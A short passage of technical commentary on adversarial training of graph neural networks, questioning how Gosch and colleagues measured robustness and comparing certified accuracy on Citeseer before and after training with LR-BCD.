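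Gosch and colleagues also used the tanh margin loss in most of their test attacks. This can overstate robustness, since GAIRAT looked strongest when the test attack used the same loss as the training attack. They partly guard against this with randomised smoothing over 100,000 altered copies of the graph, which gives guarantees that do not depend on an attack loss. On Citeseer, an ordinary GPRGNN was correct and provably unaffected by three added edges for 44.1% of nodes, compared with 69.1% after adversarial training with LR-BCD. Some of that gain may come from self-training, which only the adversarially trained model had. The guarantee also applies to the majority vote over the altered copies, not to the model's prediction on a single graph.
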